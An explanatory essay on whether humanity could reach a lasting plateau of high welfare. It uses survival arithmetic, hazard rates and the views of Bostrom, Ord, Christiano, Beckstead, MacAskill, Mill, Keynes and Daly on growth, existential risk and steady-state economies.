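# Can civilisation reach a lasting plateau of high welfare, and survive long enough to get there?

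## What a plateau in living standards would be, and how survival is measured

In discussions of humanity's long-term future, a plateau is a long period in which living standards and technology stay roughly level. The question is whether living standards could rise to a good level and stay there for a long time. Recent history offers little guidance, because living standards have been rising for almost all of it. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) puts the rise in world output per person over the twentieth century at about 860%.

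The phrase "living standards" covers income, technology and welfare, and any of these can level off without the others. Income is what people can buy. Technology, in Bostrom's broad sense, is all the useful know-how that a culture can pass on, including double-entry bookkeeping and rules of debate as well as tractors. Welfare is how well lives go for the people who live them. A country that uses its productivity gains to shorten working hours can keep inventing while its income stays flat. A poor country can grow richer for decades using machines designed elsewhere long ago, even if the world's technology stops advancing. And if people already have most of what money can do for them, income and technology can both keep rising while welfare barely changes. Saturation is the point at which more wealth or technology adds very little welfare. Whether people reach such a point, and where, is an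 empirical question.

### Four families of futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. In the first, extinction, humanity dies out and leaves no meaningful successor.

In the second family, recurrent collapse, civilisation falls, recovers and falls again without end. Bostrom points out that the cause of the collapses has to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation that arises, yet never strong enough to kill everyone. Each cycle also brings some chance of breaking out of the pattern, upwards or downwards, and unless that chance shrinks fast enough, the pattern will eventually end.

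In the third family, the plateau, the human condition settles into a kind of stasis. Bostrom describes two versions. In one, technology stays at about its present level. In the other, it advances well beyond that level but stops before it would fundamentally change human life. He considers both unlikely because he sees no good explanation of what would keep development at either level permanently.

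Posthumanity, the last family, covers any level of technological or economic development that radically alters the human condition, whether or not human biology changes. Bostrom's main example is a civilisation of human minds running as software, which would qualify because of its population size, its members' lifespans and their control over what they perceive.

Bostrom's plateau family leaves out a case that many people have in mind when they talk about progress levelling off, in which technology stops advancing because little remains to invent. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that if research never stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He does not treat this as certain. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried, or a feasible technology might never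 get built. But if the conjecture is roughly right, development has an end point, which Bostrom's later work calls technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has nearly every important capability that physical law allows.

A plateau could be early or late. An early plateau, whether chosen or forced by circumstances, lies at or not far above today's level of technology. A late plateau happens because people have developed nearly all the useful technology that is possible. Both of Bostrom's plateau trajectories are early, and a late plateau would almost certainly fall within his posthumanity family.

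Much of the disagreement about plateaus comes from confusing early plateaus with late ones. Someone who says that technology must level off one day and someone who finds this wildly implausible may be thinking of ceilings that are enormously far apart, and both may be right. The objection that a plateau would throw away most of what humanity could achieve is strong against an early plateau but very weak against a late one. The reassurance that all the dangerous inventions would already have been made applies only to a late plateau.

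### The future as an area under a curve

To compare a modest future that lasts with a splendid one that does not, some common measure is necessary. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers one. He draws a curve with time along the bottom and, on the vertical axis, the value that humanity achieves at each moment. The total value of the future is then the area under the curve, which equals its average height multiplied by its length. Measured against the present century, the future is worth

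(average value ÷ today's value) × (number of centuries to come)

and Ord thinks that either factor could quite possibly be a billion or more. For scale, he notes that humans have existed for about 300,000 years, that a typical species lasts roughly a million, and that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion more.

On this picture, a plateau is a rectangle whose height is the level of welfare and whose width is how long it lasts. A world 10% better than today's that lasts a million years has eleven times the area of one ten times as good as today's that lasts ten thousand. This is why people who expect a plateau tend to care a lot about its length.

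Under classical utilitarianism, the height of Ord's curve is all the happiness existing at that moment minus all the suffering, rather than the welfare of an average person. The curve does not measure money because, as Ord says, richer people get less out of each extra dollar. On the utilitarian measure, a civilisation could hold everyone's living standards constant, spread to more planets, and see its curve rise steeply. Other views of population give such growth less weight or none. A plateau in living standards is therefore a plateau in Ord's curve only on some theories of value, or if population levels off too.

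Ord also has to assume that value can be added up, that each piece of it belongs to a particular time, and that a benefit counts the same whenever it occurs. Someone who cares about the average welfare of everyone who will ever live cannot use the curve, because that average cannot be divided into amounts for each moment. The framework also does not cover parts of morality that are not about value, such as rules that nobody may break.

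### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

The length of the curve depends on avoiding existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In an interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord gives Andy Fitch two examples of such a loss: a ruined world whose people can never again be more than foragers, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow.

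Definitions of existential catastrophe differ on how bad a loss has to be, and the difference matters a good deal for plateaus. Bostrom includes any permanent and drastic curtailment of the potential for desirable development, so a comfortable early plateau that could never end might itself be an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) count only extinction or a similarly complete and permanent loss of welfare, so the same plateau would count as survival. The arithmetic below works for either definition, but the numbers people put into it may not be comparable.

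The central quantity is the hazard rate: the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The hazard rate added up over time is the cumulative risk, and the probability of surviving until time t is

S(t) = exp(−cumulative risk up to t)

The formula uses an exponential because survival chances multiply. To last ten thousand years, a civilisation must survive each year in turn, and its chance of surviving any one year is one minus that year's hazard. For small hazards, this is almost exactly exp(−hazard), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the yearly hazards sum to the cumulative risk. Cumulative risk can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. A cumulative risk of exactly 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival.

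If the hazard is a constant 0.1% a year, the expected time until catastrophe is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000 years. The chance of getting through the next century is about 90%, so most people living under this hazard would never see a catastrophe. Over 10,000 years, however, cumulative risk reaches 10, and the chance of survival is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Ten thousand years is roughly the time since farming began, and 1% of the span of a typical species.

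The table sets this case beside three others.

| Hazard rate | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant at 0.1% a year | 37% | about 1 in 22,000 | effectively nil |
| Constant at one in a million a year | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| Starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Starts at 0.1% a year and falls slowly: to a half after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three | 79% | 63% | 40% |

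A lasting plateau needs a hazard that is either tiny from the start or keeps falling. Even a falling hazard may not be enough for survival with no end date. In the last row, the hazard falls towards zero, but the chance of survival does too, because cumulative risk grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general condition that indefinite survival has a positive probability only if cumulative risk stays finite over all future time. Surviving a million years is easier, and a small enough constant hazard could allow it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes such as large asteroids and supervolcanoes bring a hazard below one in 870,000 a year. At that upper bound, humanity would still have about a 32% chance of lasting another million years, so natural hazards alone do not rule out a very long plateau, and the doubt is about the hazards that people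 create.

The hazard rate also connects survival to Ord's curve. If a plateau has a constant height and a constant hazard, the expected area under it is the height divided by the hazard. Halving the hazard therefore doubles the expected area, just as doubling the value of every year on the plateau would. The formula does not show which would be easier to do.

### State risk and transition risk

What happens to the hazard rate when a civilisation stops developing new technology? That depends on where the risk comes from.

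A state risk continues for as long as somebody stays in a given condition. Faulty wiring in a house, for example, may start a fire on any night, so the cumulative chance of a fire grows with every year the owners leave it alone. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from making a change and ends when the change is complete, like the risk that an electrician might get a fatal shock while rewiring the house. Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum encyclopaedia entry *State vs. step risk*, which gives asteroid impacts as an example of state risk and the development of advanced AI as an example of transition risk. A state risk always gives some reason to leave the condition sooner, but the total transition risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes, so there is no presumption in favour of hurrying or delaying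 it.

The same entry infers that most existential risk is transition risk, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be transition risks, while natural risks tend to be state risks. That seems too quick, since human-made risks can also be state risks. The danger of nuclear war, for example, lasts as long as the arsenals do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise treat a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as a feature of a technological state that keeps adding to the hazard after the research is over.

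Recent models of AI risk put both kinds into one equation. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), state risk accrues for each month that developers spend at a given level of AI capability, and step risk accrues for each unit of capability they add:

hazard rate = state risk at the current level + (step risk at that level × speed of advance)

The model then scales the whole sum down as safety knowledge grows. Its reference scenario has a 75% probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39, half of it state risk and half step risk. These are calibration values and are little guide to the real odds, but they show why cumulative risk is easier to reason with than probability. Removing the step risk halves the cumulative risk, to about 0.69, but lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 50%.

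When the speed of advance is zero, the second term of the equation is zero and only the first remains. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this to a pause in AI development: step hazard stops, while state hazard continues at the frozen level of capability and declines as researchers learn more about safety. An early plateau is a pause of this kind extended over centuries and across all technologies. The civilisation avoids the risks of the transitions it never attempts but still faces the state risks of what it has already built. To reach a late plateau, a civilisation must survive every transition, after which it faces only the state risks of a mature technology, whatever those turn out to be.

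Many economic models assume the first term is zero, which makes stagnation perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of their paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that this cannot be right if any risky technology already exists. In their own simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so a civilisation that stands still keeps the hazard it stopped with. The first row of the table shows its prospects if that hazard is 0.1% a year. The model is harsh in one respect, because people cannot become safer while their machines stay the same, even through better treaties or more caution. But under Bostrom's wide definition, institutions and techniques are also technology, so a society that kept improving them would not strictly be on a technological plateau. Anyone who proposes stopping technological progress therefore has to specify whether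 protective knowledge would stop advancing too.

Writers take three main positions. Some expect living standards to level off at a high point, after which further technology matters little and survival matters most. Some want societies to stop growing once people have enough. Others think that stopping anywhere short of what technology allows would be wasteful or fatal. They disagree about whether wellbeing levels off as wealth grows, what advanced AI would change, whether a civilisation on a plateau could stay safe for a very long time, and whether faster or slower progress makes survival more likely.

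## The case that progress levels off and survival matters more than speed

Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, argued in 2014 that faster progress does much less good in the long run than its record suggests. He was responding to an argument he often heard from academics, philanthropists and engineers. They reasoned that technological, economic and social progress has come with large gains in quality of life and in society's ability to cope with its problems, and that this pattern will probably continue, so anything that adds to progress is very valuable.

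Christiano thinks most people underestimate how much growth and technology have improved lives. He agrees that speeding up progress is a dominant concern for someone who cares only about the next hundred years, and perhaps even the next five hundred. He disagrees with people who give it that priority while saying they care about everyone who will ever live.

### From a rising past to a saturated future

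Christiano starts by arguing that if two things have always gone together and nobody knows why, it is reasonable to guess that they will keep doing so. Once somebody knows why, the better guide is whether the same mechanism will still operate. With progress, the mechanism is fairly plain. Better technology improves the lives of the people who have it and helps them develop still better technology.

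He then argues that this chain must end, because material progress cannot continue at anything like its present pace for as long as humanity might last. Eventually, further advances will make very little difference. People born after that live in what Christiano calls a "saturated" world, and their lives go about equally well whether their ancestors got there quickly or slowly. He imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. Life in the calendar years from 1800 to 1900 would be much more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would happen, just a hundred years sooner.

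Whether humanity reaches the saturated world, and in what condition, does matter to the people who would live there. Christiano thinks almost everything that could permanently change humanity's prospects is of its own making, because natural threats are too rare or too slow. Faster progress makes civilisation better at handling the problems it creates, but it also brings those problems on sooner, at almost the same rate. He would therefore rather change the balance between creating problems and solving them than speed up both, and he considers that balance about ten times as important as overall speed. The argument doesn't depend on a forecast about AI or any other technology, and Christiano says he could have made it just as well in 1500.

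Christiano considers two reasons why speed might still matter. It would matter a great deal if progress were going to stop on a fixed date, such as 2100, and the level reached by then determined everything afterwards. He finds this hard to believe, because whatever stops progress is likely to be something that people do or invent, which would come sooner if progress were faster. Alternatively, a fast-growing society might function better and so handle each danger better when it arrives. He calls this speculative, because the benefit would have to come from growing quickly rather than from being rich, and the two are hard to separate in the historical record.

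This argument requires only that welfare levels off eventually, so Christiano does not need to show that money has stopped making people happier, or that it ever will at today's level of technology.

### How long growth could last

Christiano takes from the economist Robin Hanson the premise that material progress must slow. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, works through a version of the arithmetic in *This Can't Go On*. If the world economy grew by 2% a year, roughly the recent pace in the richest countries, it would double about every 35 years and after 8,200 years would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass and if it is all hydrogen, the lightest element. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have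 to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

The exact inputs make little difference. At 2% a year, output rises tenfold about every 116 years, so if the galaxy had a thousand times as many atoms, growth could continue for only another 350 years. Slower growth would delay the limit, but even at 0.2% a year the economy would reach the same impossible size after about 81,000 years, less than a tenth of a typical species' lifespan.

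Limits on energy come sooner. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that if energy use kept growing by about 2% a year, it would match the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way within 2,500 years. Heat is the constraint on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up warming their surroundings. At that rate, the Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

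This arithmetic rules out sustaining such a rate of growth indefinitely, but it sets no useful limit on how good life could become. At 2% a year, the economy could grow a trillionfold in about 1,400 years and still be far below Karnofsky's limit. So the arithmetic supports a late plateau, but gives no reason to expect living standards to level off near where they are now.

It also leaves open how growth ends. Karnofsky lists stagnation, collapse and explosion, and he does not think a gradual slowdown is the most likely, because growth has been accelerating over thousands of years. If people could copy human minds, or build AI that served the same purpose, the economy might double every year, and it would then reach the same limits within about 250 years. Christiano's argument would still apply, but the plateau and any dangers on the way to it would come much sooner.

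Growth could also continue for a very long time without being exponential. Ord suggests that the resources of a civilisation spreading through space might grow with the cube of time, as the volume within its reach expands. The annual percentage growth rate would soon become tiny, falling to about 0.03% after 10,000 years. If the new resources went to new people, the world would not be saturated on a utilitarian measure until the expansion stopped.

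### Does value have to track matter?

A natural reply to Karnofsky is that economic value can grow without using more atoms. A better song uses no more material than a worse one. With enough creativity, people might go on improving their lives forever with the same amount of resources.

This has some merit, because people already get far more out of a kilogram of material than their ancestors did. But after 8,200 years of 2% growth, every atom in the galaxy would have to be worth several times as much as everything the world now produces, and that value would have to double in the next 35 years. Karnofsky grants that this is imaginable, but only with changes to human life far beyond anything in history. In a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021), he suggests that it might involve redesigning human experience.

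Even redesigned experience would probably have a limit. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, point out that if value depends on conscious experience, and experience depends on computation, then a given quantity of matter and energy can perform only so much computation and therefore produce only so much value. Someone could reject either assumption. Measured GDP might behave strangely over thousands of years, since statisticians would be comparing goods that have nothing in common, but this statistical problem gives no reason to think that welfare can grow exponentially forever. The premise that growth must slow looks very solid, though it is far less certain how high the limit is and when people will reach it.

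### What a year's head start is worth

One reader of Christiano's essay objected that if humanity's time is limited, skipping a year of present conditions also adds a year in the saturated world, which might be incomparably better. Christiano agreed that this could have been decisive, and said it depended on the numbers.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, Ord imagines a burst of faster progress that leaves science, technology, the economy, culture and moral norms all a year ahead of where they would have been. This shifts the entire future one year to the left on his curve of value over time, and the effect depends on what happens at the end of the curve.

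Suppose first that humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because the Sun burns out. The shift removes a year at today's value and adds one at the final value:

gain ≈ (final value − present value) × years advanced

Now suppose that the end moves forward too, because the cause is something that people would eventually invent or do. The shift still removes a year at today's value, but nothing replaces it:

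loss ≈ present value × years advanced

Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. He counts asteroids, supervolcanoes and the death of the Sun among the endings with a fixed date. The endings whose date moves with progress include nuclear war, using up resources too early, and slow stagnation through bureaucracy or decadence. He does not judge which kind is more likely, and he says explicitly that he is not calling progress bad. He complains that historians can show in great detail that progress has improved people's lives without learning anything about whether it will also bring forward the end.

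Neither formula contains the length of the future. If a civilisation's welfare rises from 1 to 100 and then stays level for a million years, the plateau is worth 100 million units. A one-year advance gains about 99 units if the end date is fixed and loses about 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. Cutting the risk of extinction before the plateau by 0.01 percentage points gains about 10,000 units. The table shows how this comparison changes with the length of the plateau.

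| Length of plateau | One-year advance, fixed end | One-year advance, moving end | Extinction risk cut by 0.01 percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 years | +99 | −1 | +10 |
| 10,000 years | +99 | −1 | +100 |
| 1,000,000 years | +99 | −1 | +10,000 |

If the end date is fixed, faster progress is worth more than greater safety when the plateau is short, and the two are worth about the same when it lasts 10,000 years. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year would give civilisation an average lifespan of only 1,000 years. The case for putting safety first is therefore much stronger if the hazard eventually becomes very low than if people always live under serious risk.

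The difficulty of each change also matters. Ord thinks that advancing progress by a full year might take about as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a year, so people can realistically advance it by something more like days. If the future lasts a million years, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term risks. He considers that improvement much more achievable. A permanent speed-up doesn't make a strong case for haste either, because little progress remains to be sped up once the plateau begins. If the climb from 1 to 100 takes 1,000 years at a steady pace and humanity's end date is fixed, making the climb 1% faster gains only about 500 units.

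Ord has also corrected a common reading of Christiano, that a plateau by itself makes faster progress worthless or even harmful. If civilisation spread across a vast number of worlds, one more year on the plateau could be worth an enormous amount. A plateau only makes survival matter more than speed. To conclude that speed is bad, someone would have to show that faster progress also brings the end of civilisation closer. Ord considers a plateau very plausible but not obvious, mainly because humanity may not last long enough to reach one. If a dangerous invention ends civilisation first, nobody reaches the plateau, and faster progress only brings the invention forward.

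### Threats that keep their own calendar

The longest dispute under Christiano's essay was about threats from outside civilisation. One commenter argued that the timing of an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a visit from aliens has nothing to do with human progress, and that a more advanced civilisation would be more likely to survive one. Such events may be very rare, but one will come eventually, and survival will then depend on how far people have advanced. The commenter noted that a risk of 0.01% a year comes to about 10% over 1,000 years of continuing progress.

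Christiano replied that the 1,000 years are irrelevant. Suppose that outside threats bring a 0.01% risk of doom each year until technology makes people safe. Advancing progress by a year spares them one year of that risk, a benefit of 0.01% however long it takes to reach safety. He estimated that the true annual risk is lower. He also thought direct protection seemed a better use of money. Cutting the risk from natural disasters by 1% for a year lowers the total risk from them about as much as speeding up all progress by 1% for a year, and the world spends vastly more on progress than on protection against asteroids.

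The objection would be strong if the risk were 0.01% a year. Avoiding one year of exposure would then be worth 10,000 units on the million-year plateau, as much as the cut in extinction risk in the table. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate for natural hazards of below one in 870,000 a year, which reduces the benefit to at most about 115 units. That roughly doubles the value of a one-year advance but doesn't change the ranking. The estimate doesn't settle the question of aliens, which Christiano sets aside mainly because their first visit would have to fall within a particular few thousand years out of hundreds of millions or more.

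The same commenter thought speed was easier to change than direction, arguing that people had clearly sped progress up but that it was not clear anyone knew how to steer it, or could tell whether they had steered it well. Christiano pointed to work on institutions, human cognition and decision-making, which he thought had succeeded in the past. He added that even saving money and spending it on later dangers would probably do more than 0.01% of good. The commenter asked what better institutional decision-making would mean in practice, and the answers, such as international cooperation and better legal systems, were rather vague.

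### Safety ahead of speed

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, lists several steps people have taken to make extinction less likely: astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth, nuclear powers have cut their stockpiles since the Cold War, and governments have set up disease surveillance. Asteroid tracking is the clearest case, since it told people where most of the dangerous objects were. The effect of the other measures on extinction risk is harder to judge, but people did at least identify a danger and work on it.

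Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development from changing its trajectory. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so the lasting effect of his work was mostly to make things happen sooner. The US Constitution could easily have been different and has been hard to change since, so writing it altered the course of events as well as the timing. Preventing extinction would be an extreme case of changing the trajectory.

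To compare improving humanity's chance of survival with speeding up progress, Beckstead assumes at least a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it lasts 100 trillion years. Its expected lifespan is then at least 10 billion years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million adds at least 10,000 expected years. He doubts that people could speed up this period's technological and moral progress by more than a few decades. In this calculation, he treats a good century as equally valuable whenever it occurs, adds the value of the centuries together, and judges gambles by their expected value.

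Nearly all of those 10 billion years come from a one-in-10,000 chance of an immense future. Many people are reluctant to let small chances of enormous outcomes decide what they do, and Beckstead devotes two chapters to this problem without claiming to solve it. But the ranking can hold without relying on such a small chance. The million-year plateau in the table would last no longer than a typical species does.

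However, faster progress may itself change the risk of extinction. Beckstead makes a rough calculation in which humanity completes the next century's development in 99 years instead of 100 and so spends less time exposed to nuclear war. The risk of extinction falls by only one in 100 million, but that adds 100 expected years, far more than the one year saved. He accepts that another rough calculation might show a loss of 100 years instead. Either way, the indirect effect on survival could easily be larger than the direct benefit of arriving early.

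*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) also ranks survival above speed, even though its estimate of the lives lost to delay is enormous. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.

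Bostrom's ranking depends on counting it as a loss when people who could have existed never do. He also considers a person-affecting view, which gives weight mainly to people who exist already or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is terrible because it cuts short existing lives, by about 40 years on average, which is a loss on a similar scale to poverty or disease. Speed then becomes more attractive, because if advanced technology could extend lives enormously, people alive today would want it to arrive before they died of old age. They would have to weigh that against the danger of catastrophe. A plateau that lasts a million years does little to change this, since they would enjoy it only if it started in their lifetimes.

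### Plateaus of very different worth

Even if safety matters more than speed, it doesn't follow that only survival matters. Beckstead resisted that conclusion in his thesis because a lasting change in values or social norms might make the whole future a hundredth or a thousandth better without preventing any catastrophe, and might be easier to achieve than preventing one. In the million-year example, permanently raising the plateau from 100 to 101 adds a million units, as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

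MacAskill and Assadi turn this into an argument against a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. They divide the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future if it is avoided) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe × change in that value)

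Maxipok is based only on the term before the plus sign. Suppose small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also make the future permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, and so 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it, but under maxipok, governments should still form one.

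The rule would be fairly harmless if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to ideal. One reason MacAskill and Assadi consider for believing this is that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually become the best kind of society. They doubt it, because powerful people could learn what is right and not care, or could deliberately avoid arguments that might change their minds.

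Another possibility is that value has a ceiling, and that most decent futures would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future much like the high plateau that many people hope for, in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, without war, on a restored Earth. Science continues to advance, so this is not strictly a technological plateau. By ordinary intuitions, nobody should trade this future for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

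MacAskill and Assadi think this intuition is weaker evidence than it seems. It supports putting survival first only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, yet high enough that the present world is not already there. Suffering also seems to have no such limit, since a hellish future ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If value has an upper limit but no lower one, even a minute chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would undermine the case for putting survival first.

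They are undecided about a third possibility, that the best uses of resources are so much better than all others that only a near-perfect future has much value. Even then, different groups might control different shares of the resources, so the future could end up anywhere between worthless and ideal. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, guesses that a surviving humanity would probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could have, but nobody has a way to measure this.

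This argument is weakest on whether improvements last. If later generations would have made the same improvement anyway, making it now only brings it forward, as with the light bulb. Ord notes that preventing an existential catastrophe is much more likely to have a lasting effect, because such a catastrophe is by definition irreversible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI or early claims to other star systems could make some arrangements permanent, perhaps this century. If nothing of that kind happens, a civilisation with a million years ahead of it has plenty of time to correct its early mistakes, and survival regains most of its priority over improvement.

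A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, suggests that most of these permanent arrangements would leave less than 10% of the value that was otherwise attainable, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Counting them would bring Maxipok much closer to what MacAskill and Assadi recommend, but "catastrophe" would then include a great deal that has nothing to do with extinction. This definition would also miss more moderate losses. A million-year plateau with welfare at 50 would not count as a catastrophe, but it would produce 50 million fewer units of welfare than one at 100. That equals the expected loss from a 50% chance of never reaching the better plateau.

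## The case for stopping growth once people have enough

Christiano's plateau lies far in the future, at a level of technology nobody can yet describe. Other writers think societies could reach a good plateau much sooner, with roughly the technology people already have, and should choose to do so. Most of them want to halt the growth of population, capital and material use, but not invention. A society that followed their advice could therefore keep developing new technology, including dangerous technology.

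### Mill's stationary state

Early economists expected growth to end. They thought profits would fall as capital accumulated, until hardly anyone had a reason to invest more. Adam Smith assumed that most people would be poor once that happened. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), agreed that growth would end but thought this would be a considerable improvement on the England he knew. He believed that the richest countries were always close to this "stationary state", and that only new inventions and investment abroad kept postponing it.

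Mill disagreed with Smith mainly about population. If the number of workers always rises, capital has to keep growing just to stop wages from falling. But if people have fewer children, workers can keep their standard of comfort without any growth. Mill thought the most advanced countries needed a better distribution of wealth, and he suggested limiting how much any one person could inherit. He described the best state as one in which, "while no one is poor, no one desires to be richer". He exempted poorer countries, where more production was still important.

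In Mill's stationary state, only capital and population stop growing. He expected culture and morals to improve faster once people stopped worrying about getting ahead. He also thought industrial invention could continue just as successfully, with the gains used to shorten working hours. He doubted that the machines invented by then had lightened anyone's daily work.

Mill's judgement that England was already rich enough looks premature now. People who say they have enough cannot easily know what they would be giving up by stopping growth. Even in 1931, a British boy could expect to live only 58.7 years, against 79 in 2011, according to official statistics cited in *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021). A stationary society might have made some of the same medical discoveries, but it would have had much less money for hospitals, sewers and laboratories.

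### Keynes's forecast and what happened to it

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Great Depression, Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, which requires growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He concluded that the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, could be solved or nearly solved by then if there were no important wars or important increase in population.

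Keynes divides needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which are for things that make them feel superior to others. Relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But people might soon meet their absolute needs well enough to prefer spending their energy on other things. Keynes thought most people would still want some work to be content, and that fifteen hours a week would be enough. He wasn't calling for growth to stop in 1930, because he thought only greed and saving could lead people out of poverty, and that both would have to remain respectable for at least another hundred years.

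Crafts compares Keynes's forecast with what happened to British men. Keynes never made a prediction about whole lifetimes, so Crafts reconstructs one from a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and what experts in the 1930s believed about life expectancy.

| | Keynes's forecast | Britain in 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output per person, relative to about 1930 | 4 to 8 times | 5.2 times |
| Men's paid working hours per year | 780 | 1,840 |
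| Rise in lifetime hours outside paid work, excluding sleep | 53% (reconstructed) | 58% |
| Rise in lifetime hours of leisure alone | 56.5% (reconstructed) | 42% |

Keynes's growth forecast did well, even though the Second World War and a quadrupling of world population broke both of its conditions. Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century* puts American output per person in 2022 at 7.3 times its 1930 level, and Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* gives a multiple of about six for Swiss income per person.

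Keynes's forecast for working hours failed, although less completely than people usually say. British men worked 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and about a quarter less in 2011. Retirement changed more. A man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of it in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011, mostly because people were living longer. Crafts argues that this helps to explain why the working week stayed long, since people have to save for those extra years. Men also did much more housework as more married women took paid jobs, so men's leisure rose less than their time away from paid work. Comparing whole lifetimes with Keynes's forecast requires guesses about what he would have assumed, but the shift towards retirement doesn't depend on those guesses.

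British men could probably have had the 15-hour week Keynes predicted by 2011. At that year's output per hour, and if output fell in proportion to men's hours, a 780-hour year would have left output per person at about 2.2 times its 1931 level, roughly where it stood in the mid-1960s. Instead, they worked and consumed more, even after reaching the level of income Keynes had envisaged. Economists have suggested that higher wages meant giving up more income for each hour off, that new products created new wants, and that people were competing with their neighbours. If competition was the main reason, many of them might have welcomed a collective decision to work less, but if they simply preferred the goods, it's harder to argue that they already had enough.

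### Daly's steady-state economy

The American economist Herman Daly turned Mill's idea into a definition and a set of policies. Daly (1974), in *The Economics of the Steady State*, defines a steady-state economy as one with a constant population and a constant stock of physical goods, which people maintain with a low "throughput". Throughput is the flow of resources that begins with mining and harvesting and ends as waste. In Daly's scheme, the stock provides the benefits (a table is useful because it is there, not because it wears out), and throughput is the cost of keeping the stock in repair. He measures efficiency as

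service ÷ throughput = (service ÷ stock) × (stock ÷ throughput)

Progress then means getting more use out of the same goods or making them last longer. If a billion refrigerators last ten years each, 100 million must be replaced every year. If they last twenty years, only 50 million must be. The second law of thermodynamics limits how far throughput can fall, and Daly thinks the human stomach and nervous system probably limit how much service a given stock can provide. He allows technology to keep changing, and a society could later choose a larger or smaller stock.

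Daly's argument that growth has to stop starts from the fact that the economy is part of the Earth, which does not grow. Ordinary economics deals with scarcity by substitution, so that people use less copper when copper becomes expensive. Daly replies that nothing can substitute for resources in general. He also borrows Keynes's two classes of needs to argue that growth becomes less useful as people get richer, because more and more of it goes to relative wants, which cannot be satisfied for everybody at once. (Whether happiness really stops rising with income is an empirical question.)

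He proposes three institutions:

- The government issues licences for a fixed number of births, which people can buy and sell.
- It sets a yearly limit on the extraction of each basic resource and auctions the right to extract.
- It sets a minimum income and a maximum for both income and wealth, because a society without growth can no longer promise the poor that they will become richer later.

Daly prefers quotas to pollution taxes because a quota caps total resource use and leaves the allocation to the market. A tax changes which resources people use, but the total can still grow. He wants the limits set well below what nature can sustain, so that the controls can be loose, and he would tighten them gradually. Revenue from auctioning the quotas could help pay for the minimum income. Birth licences seem the harshest part of the plan and the least necessary today, since fertility in most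 rich countries has fallen below replacement without them. Daly's later *Ten Point Policy Summary for Steady-State Economy* opens with auctioned resource limits, a shift of taxes from labour and capital to resource use, and limits on inequality.

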